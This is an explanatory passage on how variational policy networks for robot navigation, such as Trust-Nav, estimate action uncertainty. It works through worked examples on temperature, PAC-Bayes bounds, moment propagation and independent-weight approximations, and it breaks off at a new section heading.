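# Variational policy networks for safe robot exploration: how they estimate uncertainty and whether the estimates can guide action

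## Learning by trial when a collision is costly

A variational policy network is a neural network that controls a robot by choosing its actions. It learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. Each of its weights (the internal values that training adjusts) is a probability distribution, rather than a single number as in an ordinary network. The spread in the weights produces a spread in the output, so every action has a variance. Researchers hope to use that variance as a warning, so that a robot slows down or hands over control when its choice of action is unreliable.

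A small wheeled robot enters a building it has never seen. It can move forward, turn left or turn right. Bockrath, Ernst and colleagues (2025) used almost the same set-up in *Trustworthy navigation with variational policy in deep reinforcement learning*. They introduced a navigation system called Trust-Nav and tested it on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small research robot.

### Reward, policy and critic

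At each step the robot is in some state (its position and surroundings), takes an action, and receives a reward, a number the designer assigns to the outcome. Trust-Nav subtracts 100 points for a collision and 0.1 for a turn, and adds 1 for a step forward. Moves that do not end in a collision also earn a bounded bonus computed from the uncertainty in the robot's map and position.

The robot has no direct access to the state. It has sensor readings, which reveal part of it. (Bockrath and colleagues describe these readings in two ways, as depth images where they explain the method and as laser range readings plus an estimated position where they explain the experiments. The robot in this example has a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever each pixel shows.)

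The policy maps what the robot observes to an action or a distribution over actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of future rewards. This sum usually includes a discount, so that later rewards count for less (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). With a discount of 0.99 per step, a 100-point crash penalty ten steps ahead counts as about 90 points.

A second network, the critic, learns to predict that sum. Suppose it predicts 40 points from the robot's current position. The robot moves forward, earns 1 point, and the critic predicts 41 from the new position. With discounting, the new estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 41 = 41.59, which is 1.59 higher than the original prediction. This difference is the temporal-difference (TD) error. Training uses it to correct the critic and to make "forward" more probable in that situation. If the robot had hit a wall and ended its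 run, the error would have been −140, and training would have made "forward" much less probable.

The robot learns what an action is worth by taking it, since nobody gives it the right answer. If it always took the action with the best prediction so far, it might never discover that a left turn leads to a better route, so it also has to try actions that look worse. The crudest way to do this is the epsilon-greedy rule, under which the robot usually takes the best-looking action but, with a small probability epsilon, picks one at random.

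### Safety while learning, and safety afterwards

An agent that tries a bad action in a video game loses some points. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes exploration as taking actions whose consequences the agent does not understand well, and points out that a physical machine may wreck itself or end up somewhere it cannot leave. Epsilon-greedy exploration does nothing to prevent this. More sophisticated exploration might be even worse, because following a bad plan for many steps can do more harm than taking one random action.

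Engineers often try to prevent collisions with a hard-coded rule, such as "stop if anything is closer than 20 centimetres". This works when they can list in advance everything that might go wrong, but it fails if the distance sensor misses an obstacle. They can also train the robot in simulation, where crashes do no damage, but a simulator leaves out some things that the robot will later encounter.

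*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy example to show where accidents during learning come from. An agent crosses a grid of ten squares to reach a goal next to a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for reaching the goal. One route runs along a ledge, where wind has a 5 per cent chance of knocking the agent off. The expected return is 4.8 on this route, while the detour always returns 4, so an agent that maximises expected reward should take the ledge. Over 30 training runs, the epsilon-greedy agent fell most often, because it took the ledge and also stepped at random. Agents that penalised actions with unpredictable outcomes learned to take the detour.

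So the falls had two causes: a score that made the risk worth taking, and random steps in a dangerous place. A heavy collision penalty like Trust-Nav's addresses the first cause but does much less about the second, since the robot learns about the penalty by colliding.

Safe exploration requires the robot to stay safe while it learns. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) have the designer set a limit on expected cost, such as a cost for collisions, which the policy must meet in every training episode, including the first. The robot may still perform poorly during training, for example by moving slowly or taking long detours. Their guarantee holds with high probability, and it assumes a well-calibrated model of how the robot moves and a cautious policy to fall back on. Because the limit applies to expected cost, a robot that meets it may still touch a wall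 occasionally. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) pursue the same goal by drawing a finite set of plausible models of the robot's motion and requiring the plan to satisfy the safety constraints under all of them. They tested the method in simulation and on real robots.

Safety during training is separate from safety after deployment, which depends on how the finished policy copes with the building. A robot may crash ten thousand times in simulation and then drive well in a real corridor, or learn without a collision in one building and then hit something in the next. Trust-Nav's experiments test the finished policy. Bockrath and colleagues trained it in a clean simulator, where a collision only lowers the score, and added sensor noise afterwards. They mostly use "exploration" to mean driving through unmapped rooms, which a robot can do with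 a policy that no longer changes.

### Weights as distributions

An ordinary trained network gives one answer per input, and that answer doesn't show whether training included many similar inputs or none. A Bayesian neural network is meant to fix this. It starts from a prior, a distribution over the weights that expresses the designer's assumptions before seeing any data, often a bell curve around zero with the same width for every weight. The data then raise the probability of weight settings that explain them well and lower the probability of the others, and the result is the posterior. To get a prediction for a new depth image, one can imagine drawing many networks from the posterior and passing the image through each. The more their predictions differ, the less the data have settled the answer.

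Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of useful size, because that would require comparing every possible combination of weights. Sampling from the posterior is also hard, because the space of weights has many dimensions and the posterior has many separate peaks (*The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters*, 2025).

Variational inference approximates the true posterior using a simple family of distributions, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight. It adjusts the means and widths until the result is as close as possible to the posterior. This is feasible because, as Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025) explain in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, minimising the distance to an unknown posterior is equivalent to maximising a quantity that one can compute. In the form that *Uncertainty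 in Machine Learning* (2026) gives, the training loss has one term that penalises weights that explain the data badly and another that penalises weight distributions that stray from the prior.

The balance between these parts matters if the variance is to be used as a warning. *Rapid Parameter Inference with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a study of how to locate the source of a radioactive plume, notes that with little data the prior term has more influence and the fitted distribution stays near the prior. This is reasonable, since a network with little experience should be unsure, but it also means that the early variance depends heavily on the width chosen for the prior. In Trust-Nav, the prior's variance is one such setting. A variance of 0.4 at the policy's output can be interpreted only by comparing it with other readings from the same network.

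### One variance, several causes

Even with a perfect posterior, a variance at the policy's output could reflect quite different things.

The spread in a policy's actions may be exploration noise, randomness that the designer keeps in the policy so that the robot keeps trying different actions. For example, training may have shown that "forward" is best in an empty corridor, while a setting in the training program still holds the probability of a turn at 10 per cent. Designers often maintain this randomness with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for a spread-out policy. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this bonus in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular training method, and showed that its usual form pushes the spread upward with constant force, however large the spread already is. They trained a simulated leg with 80 muscles on the same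 task with and without the bonus. With it, 3.9 per cent of the raw muscle commands fell outside a range of −10 to 10. Without it, the share was about one in a billion at most. The average commands also moved, so the spread does not explain the whole difference.

In standard PPO, the action variance is a single learned value for each component of the action and does not depend on what the robot observes, as Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues (2024) point out in *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The variance would therefore be the same in front of an open hall and in front of a staircase. To let the variance change with the scene, Flögel and colleagues had to add an output to the network.

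A policy may also spread its probability across actions because the choice does not matter. If a pillar stands in the middle of a corridor with equal room on both sides, a good policy may split its probability evenly between left and right. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) make this point in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* to argue against reading uncertainty directly from action probabilities. In their tests, neither the policy's entropy nor the probability of its top action reliably indicated that the agent had reached an unfamiliar state.

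Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the sensors, the motion or the surroundings. For example, the robot's wheels slip by varying amounts, and in poor conditions its depth camera reads the same wall as 1.8 metres away in one frame and 2.3 in the next. A thousand more hours of driving would let the network learn exactly how noisy the camera is, but reducing the noise takes a better camera or averaging several frames. Exploration noise is not fully separate from aleatoric uncertainty, because *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lists the policy's own randomness among the sources of aleatoric uncertainty in the targets that train the critic. Noise that a designer adds on purpose can therefore make the value estimate less predictable.

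Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of experience. For example, a robot trained among plaster walls and wooden doors may encounter a glass door for the first time. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that laser light may pass straight through the pane, so the obstacle never appears on the map, and that a camera mostly records the scene behind the glass or a reflection in it. In a depth image, the pane may leave a patch of missing data, which earlier work cited in *TOPGN* (2024) used to detect glass. A policy that has never seen such a patch has no basis for choosing an action, so its variance should be high.

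Epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more experience. Clements and colleagues, who estimate uncertainty about the predicted return rather than the action, check their estimates against two extremes. With no data, all the uncertainty is epistemic, and with unlimited data, all of it is aleatoric. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, list this shrinkage among the properties that a good estimate should have, along with higher values in environments very different from the training one. An estimate described as epistemic may not have these properties.

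Even a more elaborate Bayesian method would fail at the glass door if the camera returned clean distances to the corridor behind the pane. The image would be the same as that of an open corridor, which the robot has seen many times. Because the policy computes its variance from the image, the variance would be just as low, and the robot would drive into the glass.

Mixing these sources causes problems for both exploration and caution. A robot that seeks high variance in order to learn may be drawn to places where there is little to find out. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) raises this problem for estimates that combine the two kinds of uncertainty. Such a robot might, for example, keep returning to a badly lit hallway where the camera will always be noisy. To be cautious, the robot should probably slow down for both noisy and unfamiliar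 images, but it has no reason to slow down because a training setting keeps 10 per cent of its probability on turns.

### What the robot would need from the number

Bockrath and colleagues describe Trust-Nav's action variance as a means of self-assessment, with high variance signalling low confidence. Trust-Nav's reward suggests roughly how precisely the robot would need to estimate collision risk to choose between moving forward and turning. If we ignore the mapping bonus and everything after the next step, moving forward with a collision probability of *p* is worth 1 − 101*p* points on average, and turning is worth −0.1. The robot should therefore turn once *p* exceeds about 1.1 per cent, or sooner if a crash also ends the run and forfeits later rewards.

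A variance that rises when someone adds noise to the camera images shows only that the output responds to disturbance, which might have nothing to do with collisions. If the variance were reliably higher in the seconds before a crash than during ordinary driving, the robot could use it as an alarm, with a threshold that engineers set from recorded crashes and false alarms. The threshold would have to limit false alarms, because a robot that stops too often cannot complete its route. To act on the 1.1 per cent directly, the robot would need a variance that translates into a probability of failure that matches how often failures occur, a property known as calibration. Which of these does a variational policy's variance provide, and is it enough to justify changing what the robot does?

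## What a probability distribution over policies means

The variance of a variational policy's action comes from the spread in its weights, so its meaning depends on what sets that spread. In supervised learning this is fairly clear. Suppose a network must predict the distance to a wall from a depth image, and every training image comes with a measured distance. The posterior favours weights whose predictions fit the measurements, and each further labelled image adds evidence. Khan, Nielsen and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning by Weight-Perturbation in Adam*, give the variance of a single weight, under the usual Gaussian approximation, as

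1 / (*Ns* + λ)

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* measures how sharply the average error rises as the weight moves away from its best value, and λ is the precision of the prior (one divided by its variance). The posterior variance shrinks as *N* grows, so a wide posterior can indicate a lack of experience.

A robot that learns by reinforcement has no such labels, so something else has to take their place.

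### Return instead of labels

Liu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2017), in *Stein Variational Policy Gradient*, use the expected return *J*(θ), the average sum of discounted rewards that a policy with weights θ would earn. They look for the distribution *q* over weights that maximises

average of *J*(θ) under *q* − α × KL(*q*, *q*₀)

where *q*₀ is the prior and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far *q* has moved from the prior. The designer chooses α, which Liu and colleagues call a temperature. Without the KL term, the best *q* would put all its probability on the policy with the highest return. With it, the solution is

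*q*(θ) ∝ *q*₀(θ) × exp(*J*(θ)/α)

If two policies are equally probable under the prior and one earns 10 points more than the other, then at a temperature of 10 the better policy is about 2.7 times as probable as the worse one. At a temperature of 1, it is about 22,000 times as probable.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with exp(*J*/α) in place of the likelihood, the probability of the data given the weights. Liu and colleagues rightly put "posterior" and "likelihood" in quotation marks, because exp(*J*/α) is not the probability of anything the robot observed.

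To approximate this distribution, Liu and colleagues trained 16 policies in parallel. Each update uses a policy's own experience and that of policies with similar weights to move it towards higher return. A repulsive term pushes the policies apart so that they do not all settle on the same solution. On a task where a cart must swing a pole upright, the best of the 16 scored 437, compared with 420 for the best of 16 policies trained separately and 309 for a single policy trained on all the data. A temperature parameter sets the strength of the repulsion, and a value of 10 worked best. At 100, the repulsion kept the policies from settling on good solutions, and near zero the policies behaved as if trained separately.

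These experiments support the method as a way to find good policies, but Liu and colleagues kept the best of the 16 policies after training and did not check whether disagreement among them predicted failure.

### A width that ignores the number of episodes

A policy with a single weight *w* shows what sets the width. Let the prior be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the expected return be

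*J*(*w*) = 10 − 2(*w* − 1)²

The best weight is 1, which earns 10 points, and a weight of 2 earns 8. The curvature of this return (the size of its second derivative) is 4. Dividing *J* by α and taking the exponential gives a Gaussian with precision 4/α. The prior has precision 1, and precisions add when Gaussians multiply, so the variance of the result is

1 / (1 + 4/α)

At a temperature of 0.4, this is 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.091. At 0.2, it is 1/(1 + 20), or about 0.048. The formula does not include the number of episodes.

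For comparison, suppose the same weight has the same prior, but the learner receives direct measurements of its correct value, each with noise of variance 1. This is the simplest form of Bayesian regression, and the weight's posterior variance after *N* measurements is 1/(1 + *N*).

| Episodes or measurements | Policy, α = 0.4 | Policy, α = 0.2 | Regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.048 | 0.091 |
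| 100 | 0.091 | 0.048 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.048 | 0.0010 |

Setting the temperature to 0.4 therefore gives the policy the same width that regression reaches after ten measurements, and the designer can do this before the robot has moved.

The variance depends just as much on the units of the reward. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the ranking of policies stays the same, but the curvature becomes 40. At a temperature of 0.4, the variance then drops to 1/101, or 0.0099, the same as after 100 measurements in the regression.

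In practice the robot has to estimate *J* from its runs. With few runs the estimate is poor, so the fitted distribution may be centred on the wrong weight. If the estimated curve peaks at 0.3 instead of 1 but has the same curvature, the variance is still 0.091. Liu and colleagues ran their experiments with 10,000 samples per policy in each update and again with 5,000. Halving the batch makes the estimates noisier but does not change the target distribution.

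*Variational Inference for Policy Gradient* (Xu, 2018) fits the same kind of distribution with an independent Gaussian for each weight, which is closer to the variational policy networks considered here. The paper derives the method but reports no experiments. The return term narrows each weight's standard deviation σ, because samples far from a good weight give lower returns, and an entropy term of 1/σ widens it. In the one-weight example without a prior, the two effects balance when 4σ/α = 1/σ, which gives a variance of α/4, or 0.1 at a temperature α of 0.4. Again, this variance does not depend on the number of episodes. Whether Trust-Nav's weights behave this way depends on its training loss, which a later section covers.

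### What such a width can reveal

The width shows how much a weight can change before the return suffers. That is useful to know, and it has some connection with experience. Suppose one weight affects the action only when a glass door is in view, and the training buildings have no glass doors. Changing this weight has no effect on the return, so its variance stays at the prior value of 1. If the robot later meets a glass door that its camera registers as unusual, this weight comes into play and the action variance rises. (Real networks share most of their weights between situations, so the effect would be weaker.)

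Now suppose that one training run in a hundred includes a glass door. The curvature of the weight's contribution to the average return falls from 4 to 0.04, so at a temperature of 0.4 the weight's variance is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The variance is the same after 100 runs, when the robot has met about one glass door, as after 100,000 runs, when it has met about a thousand. It reflects how common glass doors are in training and how much they matter for the return, but not how many the robot has seen.

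A weight's distribution may also stay wide because the weight controls a choice that doesn't affect reward, such as which side of a pillar to pass. So a large variance might mean that the robot has never or rarely faced the situation, or that either action is fine. The variance might also be small only because the designer chose a low temperature.

### Random weights as a search method

Before this Bayesian reading, researchers used distributions over policy weights simply to try out different behaviours. *Model-Based Policy Gradients with Parameter-Based Exploration by Least-Squares Conditional Density Estimation* (Mori, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2013) describes this method, called policy gradients with parameter-based exploration. The robot draws a set of weights from a Gaussian at the start of each run and follows the resulting policy without adding noise to its actions. After several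 runs, training shifts the Gaussian towards the draws that earned more reward. It also widens the Gaussian if draws far from the centre did better than average, and narrows it if they did worse.

If a policy adds fresh noise at every step, it is hard to tell which of the many random choices in a run led to the result, and the noise in the estimated policy gradient can grow with the length of the run. Drawing the policy only once per run prevents this growth and makes the behaviour more consistent. A robot might keep slightly to the left for a whole corridor instead of jittering from side to side. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites a simulated reaching task on which exploration by episode beat exploration by time step. According to *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the approach becomes harder to use as the number of parameters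 grows.

This method has no KL term to keep the distribution wide. In the one-weight example, a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² gives an average return of 10 − 2(μ − 1)² − 2σ². Any spread lowers the average return, so training drives the variance to zero. A variance near zero then means that the search has finished, though it may have settled at the wrong value.

Khan and colleagues used random weights for both purposes in the same paper. Their formula for supervised learning includes the number of examples. For reinforcement learning, they set that number to 1 and state that parameter-based exploration "is not a VI problem", where VI stands for variational inference. When they trained Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the prior alone would have given the weights a standard deviation of 10,000, and almost every action would have been at its maximum or minimum, so they added a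 constant that capped the standard deviation of the sampled weights at 0.01. Their method learned faster than the alternatives at first, but versions using Adam, a standard optimiser, had caught up by 3 million steps. The cap of 0.01 is sensible for exploration, but it does not measure uncertainty about the policy.

### Making the width depend on experience

One remedy is to lower the temperature during training, which both Liu and colleagues and Xu suggest as a way to explore early and exploit later. This can also make the distribution's width reflect how much experience the robot has had. If the temperature is 4/*n* after *n* episodes, the variance in the one-weight example is 1/(1 + *n*), as in the regression. The weight for the rare glass doors also has the right variance, 1/(1 + *n*/100), where *n*/100 is the number of runs that included one.

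*A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) provides a theoretical basis for this. It shows that one can update beliefs coherently with the exponential of a negative loss, even when the loss does not correspond to a probability of the data. The exponent in that framework uses the loss summed over all observations, whereas *J* is an average. Dividing *J* by a temperature proportional to 1/*n* makes it proportional to the sum.

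The designer still has to choose the constant in the temperature, which sets how much each episode counts. After 100 episodes, a temperature of 4/*n* gives a variance of 0.0099, while 40/*n* gives 0.091. In regression, by contrast, the measurement noise determines how much each measurement should count. *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (2017) proposes a way to calibrate the constant for general losses, and warns that too small a weight on the loss underplays the data relative to the prior. Liu and colleagues kept their temperature fixed in their main experiments.

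#### Treating the return as uncertain

A more thorough remedy is to treat *J* as unknown to the robot. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats a policy's expected return as a random variable, because the learner is uncertain about the process that generates the rewards. The robot's observations then serve as the labelled data, because they show how the world responds, although they don't show which action was right. *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions in Markov Decision Process* (2019) gives conditions under which beliefs about the environment concentrate on the truth as the number of completed episodes grows.

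In *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, Ortega and Braun (2013) show how to turn a robot's beliefs about its environment into a distribution over policies. They assume that the designer knows the best policy for each possible environment. If the robot thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is in environment A, the best policy for A gets a probability of 30 per cent. Drawing one policy from this distribution and following it is called Thompson sampling. Only observations change the robot's beliefs, because it cannot learn about the environment from the fact that it chose an action.

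Averaging the return over the robot's beliefs and putting the average into the exponential does not widen the policy distribution to reflect the robot's uncertainty. In the one-weight example, suppose the robot's beliefs about the best weight have mean *m* and variance *v*. The average return is then 10 − 2(*w* − *m*)² − 2*v*. The uncertainty lowers the whole curve by 2*v* but leaves the curvature at 4, so the policy distribution is as wide as before. Ortega and Braun's construction would instead give the policy weight a variance of *v*, which shrinks as the robot learns.

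O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, raise the same problem for a related family of methods, set out in Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018). These methods set each action's probability by exponentiating its expected reward. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' example, one action pays 1 point, another pays either +2 or −2 with equal probability, and the rest pay slightly less than 1. The uncertain action has a 50 per cent chance of being the best, but its expected reward is 0, so with ten actions and a temperature of 1 it gets a probability of only about 4 per cent. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that such methods perform well on problems where exploration is not the bottleneck.

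The full Bayesian treatment is hard to compute. Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, define the posterior probability that the optimal policy visits a given state and takes a given action there, find it intractable in most cases, and approximate it. Ghavamzadeh, Engel and Valko (2026), in *Bayesian Policy Gradient and Actor-Critic Algorithms*, take on a smaller task. They model the gradient of the return, the direction in which to change the weights, and compute its uncertainty from the observed runs. They can use this uncertainty to choose the size of each update, but it measures how well the data determine the next improvement to the policy, not how reliable the current action is.

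#### Bounds that include the sample size

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") also works with a prior and a fitted distribution over weights, but it does not require the fitted distribution to be a true posterior. It bounds how much worse the policies may perform on new runs than they did on the recorded ones. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, derive such a bound for reinforcement learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true expected return, averaged over the fitted distribution, is no lower than the estimate from the recorded runs minus a penalty. For long runs the penalty is approximately

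√[ *R*² τ (KL + ln(√2/δ)) / (*T*(1 − γ²)) ]

Here *T* is the number of recorded runs, *R* the maximum reward per step, γ the discount factor, and τ the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the starting position stops mattering. KL is again the divergence from the prior.

Like Liu and colleagues' objective, this lower bound trades return against divergence from the prior, but the relative weight of the two now also depends on the number of runs. With the other terms held constant, the counterpart of the temperature falls roughly as 1/√*T*. If it were 0.4 after 100 runs, it would be about 0.04 after 10,000, and the variance in the one-weight example would fall from 0.091 to 0.0099. More data therefore narrows the distribution, though more slowly than in regression.

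Zitouni and colleagues built the bound into a learning algorithm with an independent Gaussian for each policy weight, and tested it on four simulated walking and running tasks. The guaranteed return rose during training, and the policies performed about as well as those from the standard algorithm on which the method was based. The guarantee depends on an estimate of the mixing time, and if that estimate is too low, the guaranteed return will be higher than is justified. The guarantee also requires rewards between zero and a fixed maximum, and the penalty grows in proportion to that maximum. A reward like Trust-Nav's, with 100 points for a collision and 1 for a step forward, would have to be shifted into that range and would make the bound much looser.

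Zitouni and colleagues use "safety" to mean that measured performance reliably predicts performance on new runs, which they distinguish from avoiding obstacles. Their bound applies to the return averaged over whole runs in the same kind of environment. A policy with a good guaranteed average could still hit a glass door that appears in one run in a thousand, and the bound would not change as the robot approached the door.

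## Computing an action and its variance in one pass

A robot approaching a glass door needs to compute the variance of its action from the current image before it takes the next step. Passing the image through many networks drawn from the fitted distribution would give an estimate, but that takes time. Trust-Nav instead uses formulas to carry a mean and a covariance matrix (the variances of several quantities and how they vary together) through the network in one pass, from the image to the action. This is called moment propagation, because the mean and variance are the first two moments of a distribution.

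The method comes from image recognition. *Extended Variational Inference for Propagating Uncertainty in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dera, Rasool and Bouaynaya, 2019) presented a first version. *PremiUm-CNN* (Dera, Bouaynaya and colleagues, 2021) extended the method and tested it on handwritten digits, small photographs, radar images and brain scans. *Robust Active Simultaneous Localization and Mapping Based on Bayesian Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Pedraza and Dera, 2023) applied it to a robot that maps unknown rooms, and Trust-Nav builds on that system.

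### One variance per filter

Trust-Nav's policy is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image. Each filter is a block of weights that responds to a local pattern, such as an edge. Bockrath and colleagues use ten layers. The first three have 32 filters of 5 × 5 pixels, the next three have 64 filters of 3 × 3, and the next three have 128 filters of 1 × 1, which recombine the earlier results at each location. The last layer is fully connected and produces the action. The critic has the same layout but ordinary weights, whereas Pedraza and Dera put distributions on the weights of both the policy and the critic.

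Every policy weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance *c*. The fitted distribution gives each weight an independent Gaussian with its own mean, but all the weights in a filter share one variance. A filter in the second layer covers 5 × 5 pixels in each of 32 channels, so its 800 weights share a variance. If the depth image has one channel, the nine convolutional layers contain about 185,000 weights and only 672 variances.

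Trust-Nav uses one variance for all the weights in a filter, which keeps the method compact but limits what the variances can represent. A weight that matters only for glass doors could keep its wide prior variance if it had its own. Because the variance is shared, training narrows it for every weight in the filter if the other weights matter in ordinary corridors.

### The evidence lower bound

Training fits the means and variances by maximising the evidence lower bound (ELBO), so called because it can never exceed the log probability of the data, which statisticians call the evidence:

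ELBO = average of ln *p*(*a* | *s*, *W*) under *q* − KL(*q*, *p*₀)

Here *a* is the action taken in state *s*, *W* is the set of weights, *q* is the fitted distribution and *p*₀ is the prior. The recorded actions are the data in the first term.

For independent Gaussians the KL term has an exact formula, which Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, give in its standard form. A weight with mean *m* and variance *s* contributes

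½ × [ *m*²/*c* + *s*/*c* − 1 − ln(*s*/*c*) ]

This is zero when the weight's distribution matches the prior. A weight with mean 0.5 and variance 0.04 contributes about 1.25 if the prior variance *c* is 1. Bockrath and colleagues' printed formula does not divide the squared mean by *c*. That makes no difference when *c* is 1, as in Dera and colleagues' version. But if *c* were 0.1, the same weight would contribute 0.28 instead of 1.41, so code that followed the printed formula would penalise large weights much less than the stated prior implies.

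The other term has no exact formula in a deep network. Bockrath and colleagues approximate it with the mean μ and variance *v* that the network computes for the action. For a single output it becomes

−½ × average over time steps of [ ln *v* + (*a* − μ)²/*v* ]

If the recorded actions typically differ from the predicted mean by 0.3, the variance that maximises this expression is 0.3², or 0.09. (Training also multiplies the term by the critic's TD error, so that the policy moves towards actions that went well.)

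Bayesian regression normally separates aleatoric and epistemic variance, but Trust-Nav uses a single variance, *v*, for both. It computes *v* from the uncertainty in the weights and uses it as the variance of the action distribution, from which the robot samples its moves during training. The variance meant to measure uncertainty in the weights is therefore also the exploration noise, and training cannot change one without changing the other.

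### Passing a mean and a variance through a layer

A layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Suppose an input has mean μ and variance *v*, and an independent weight has mean *m* and variance *s*. The variance of their product is

*vs* + *m*²*v* + μ²*s*

The term *m*²*v* is the uncertainty that arrives from earlier layers, scaled by the weight. The term μ²*s* is the weight's own uncertainty, scaled by the input, and *vs* accounts for both varying at once. For whole vectors of inputs and weights, the same formula reads

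tr(Σₓ Σ_w) + μₓᵀ Σ_w μₓ + μ_wᵀ Σₓ μ_w

where μ and Σ are the mean vectors and covariance matrices, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Dera and colleagues prove this using only the independence of inputs and weights, so this step is exact.

Two units that receive the same uncertain inputs will vary together, so the method also has to track covariances. Dera and colleagues prove that, for two different filters with independent weights, only the term that carries uncertainty forward from earlier layers remains. Bockrath and colleagues give all three terms for this case too. That form suits a single filter applied at two places in the image, but the terms containing Σ_w should be zero for two independent filters.

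In the first layer, a neuron's inputs are fixed numbers. If the inputs are 1 and 2, the weight means are 0.5 and −0.2, and both weight variances are 0.04, then the neuron's mean is 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1. Because the inputs have no variance, only the μ²*s* term contributes to the neuron's variance, which is 0.04 × (1² + 2²) = 0.2.

The neuron then applies a non-linear activation function, without which the layers would be equivalent to a single layer. The ReLU, a common choice, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. To carry the mean and variance through the activation function, Trust-Nav uses a first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces the function with its tangent line at the mean. The new mean is the function's value at the old mean, and the new variance is the old variance times the squared slope there. At 0.1 the ReLU has a slope of 1, so the mean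 stays at 0.1 and the variance at 0.2.

Dera and colleagues argue that this may be good enough because the ReLU consists of two straight pieces. It is, if nearly all of the distribution lies on one side of the bend at zero. Here the standard deviation is 0.45, and about 41 per cent of the distribution lies below zero, where the ReLU cuts it off. For a Gaussian with mean *m* and standard deviation σ, the exact mean after a ReLU is

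*m*Φ(*m*/σ) + σφ(*m*/σ)

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. A similar formula gives the variance. The table compares these values with the Taylor rule, for this neuron and for one whose second weight has a mean of −0.3, which moves the mean before the ReLU from 0.1 to −0.1.

| Second weight's mean | Taylor mean | Exact mean | Taylor variance | Exact variance |
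| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.2 | 0.087 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.051 |

With −0.2, the Taylor rule more than doubles the variance. With −0.3, the slope at the mean is zero, so the rule gives an output of zero with zero variance, even though the neuron is active for about 41 per cent of plausible weights.

The errors carry over to the next layer. If the next weight has mean 0.5 and variance 0.04, the first neuron contributes a variance of 0.058 under the Taylor rule, compared with an exact value of 0.027. The second contributes 0 instead of 0.016. The rule gives the second neuron's output a mean and variance of zero, so all three terms of its contribution vanish, including the one for the next weight's own uncertainty.

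Across many neurons, the overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. For these two neurons, the average variance after the ReLU is 0.1 by the Taylor rule and 0.069 exactly. But different neurons fall just above or below zero for different images, so a variance that is roughly right on average may still be too low for an image of an unfamiliar obstacle.

### What independent weights leave out

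Training introduces a second approximation by treating all weights as independent. Suppose a unit adds two pixels, each multiplied by a weight, and both pixels are 1 in every training image because they always lie on the same wall. The data then determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. If each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the sum is measured 100 times with noise of variance 1, the true posterior variance is about 0.01 for the sum and 2 for the difference.

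An independent Gaussian for each weight cannot represent this. The fit that maximizes the ELBO gives each weight a variance of 1/101, or about 0.01, so both the sum and the difference get a variance of about 0.02. This is twice the true value for familiar images. For an image in which one pixel is 1 and the other −1, it is about a hundred times too small, even though no training image contained this combination. Thompson and colleagues list poor uncertainty estimates for inputs unlike the training data as a general weakness of such fits.

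Bockrath and colleagues assume the weights are independent because a full covariance matrix, with about 34 billion entries for 185,000 weights, would be too large to estimate and store. They also argue that the assumption encourages filters to pick up uncorrelated features. This argument is less convincing because the assumption concerns the spread of the weights around their means, and two filters with independent spreads can still have identical means.

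They propose structured covariances as future work. A low-rank covariance stores a few directions in which weights vary together. In the two-pixel example, one direction, in which one weight rises as the other falls, would be enough. A Kronecker-factored covariance builds a large matrix from several small ones. For a filter of 5 × 5 pixels and 32 channels, a full covariance matrix has 640,000 entries, while separate matrices for height, width and channels have 25 + 25 + 1,024 = 1,074 in total. Dera and colleagues had already defined such a structure in 2021 but reduced it to one variance per filter in their experiments.

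### The cost of sampling instead

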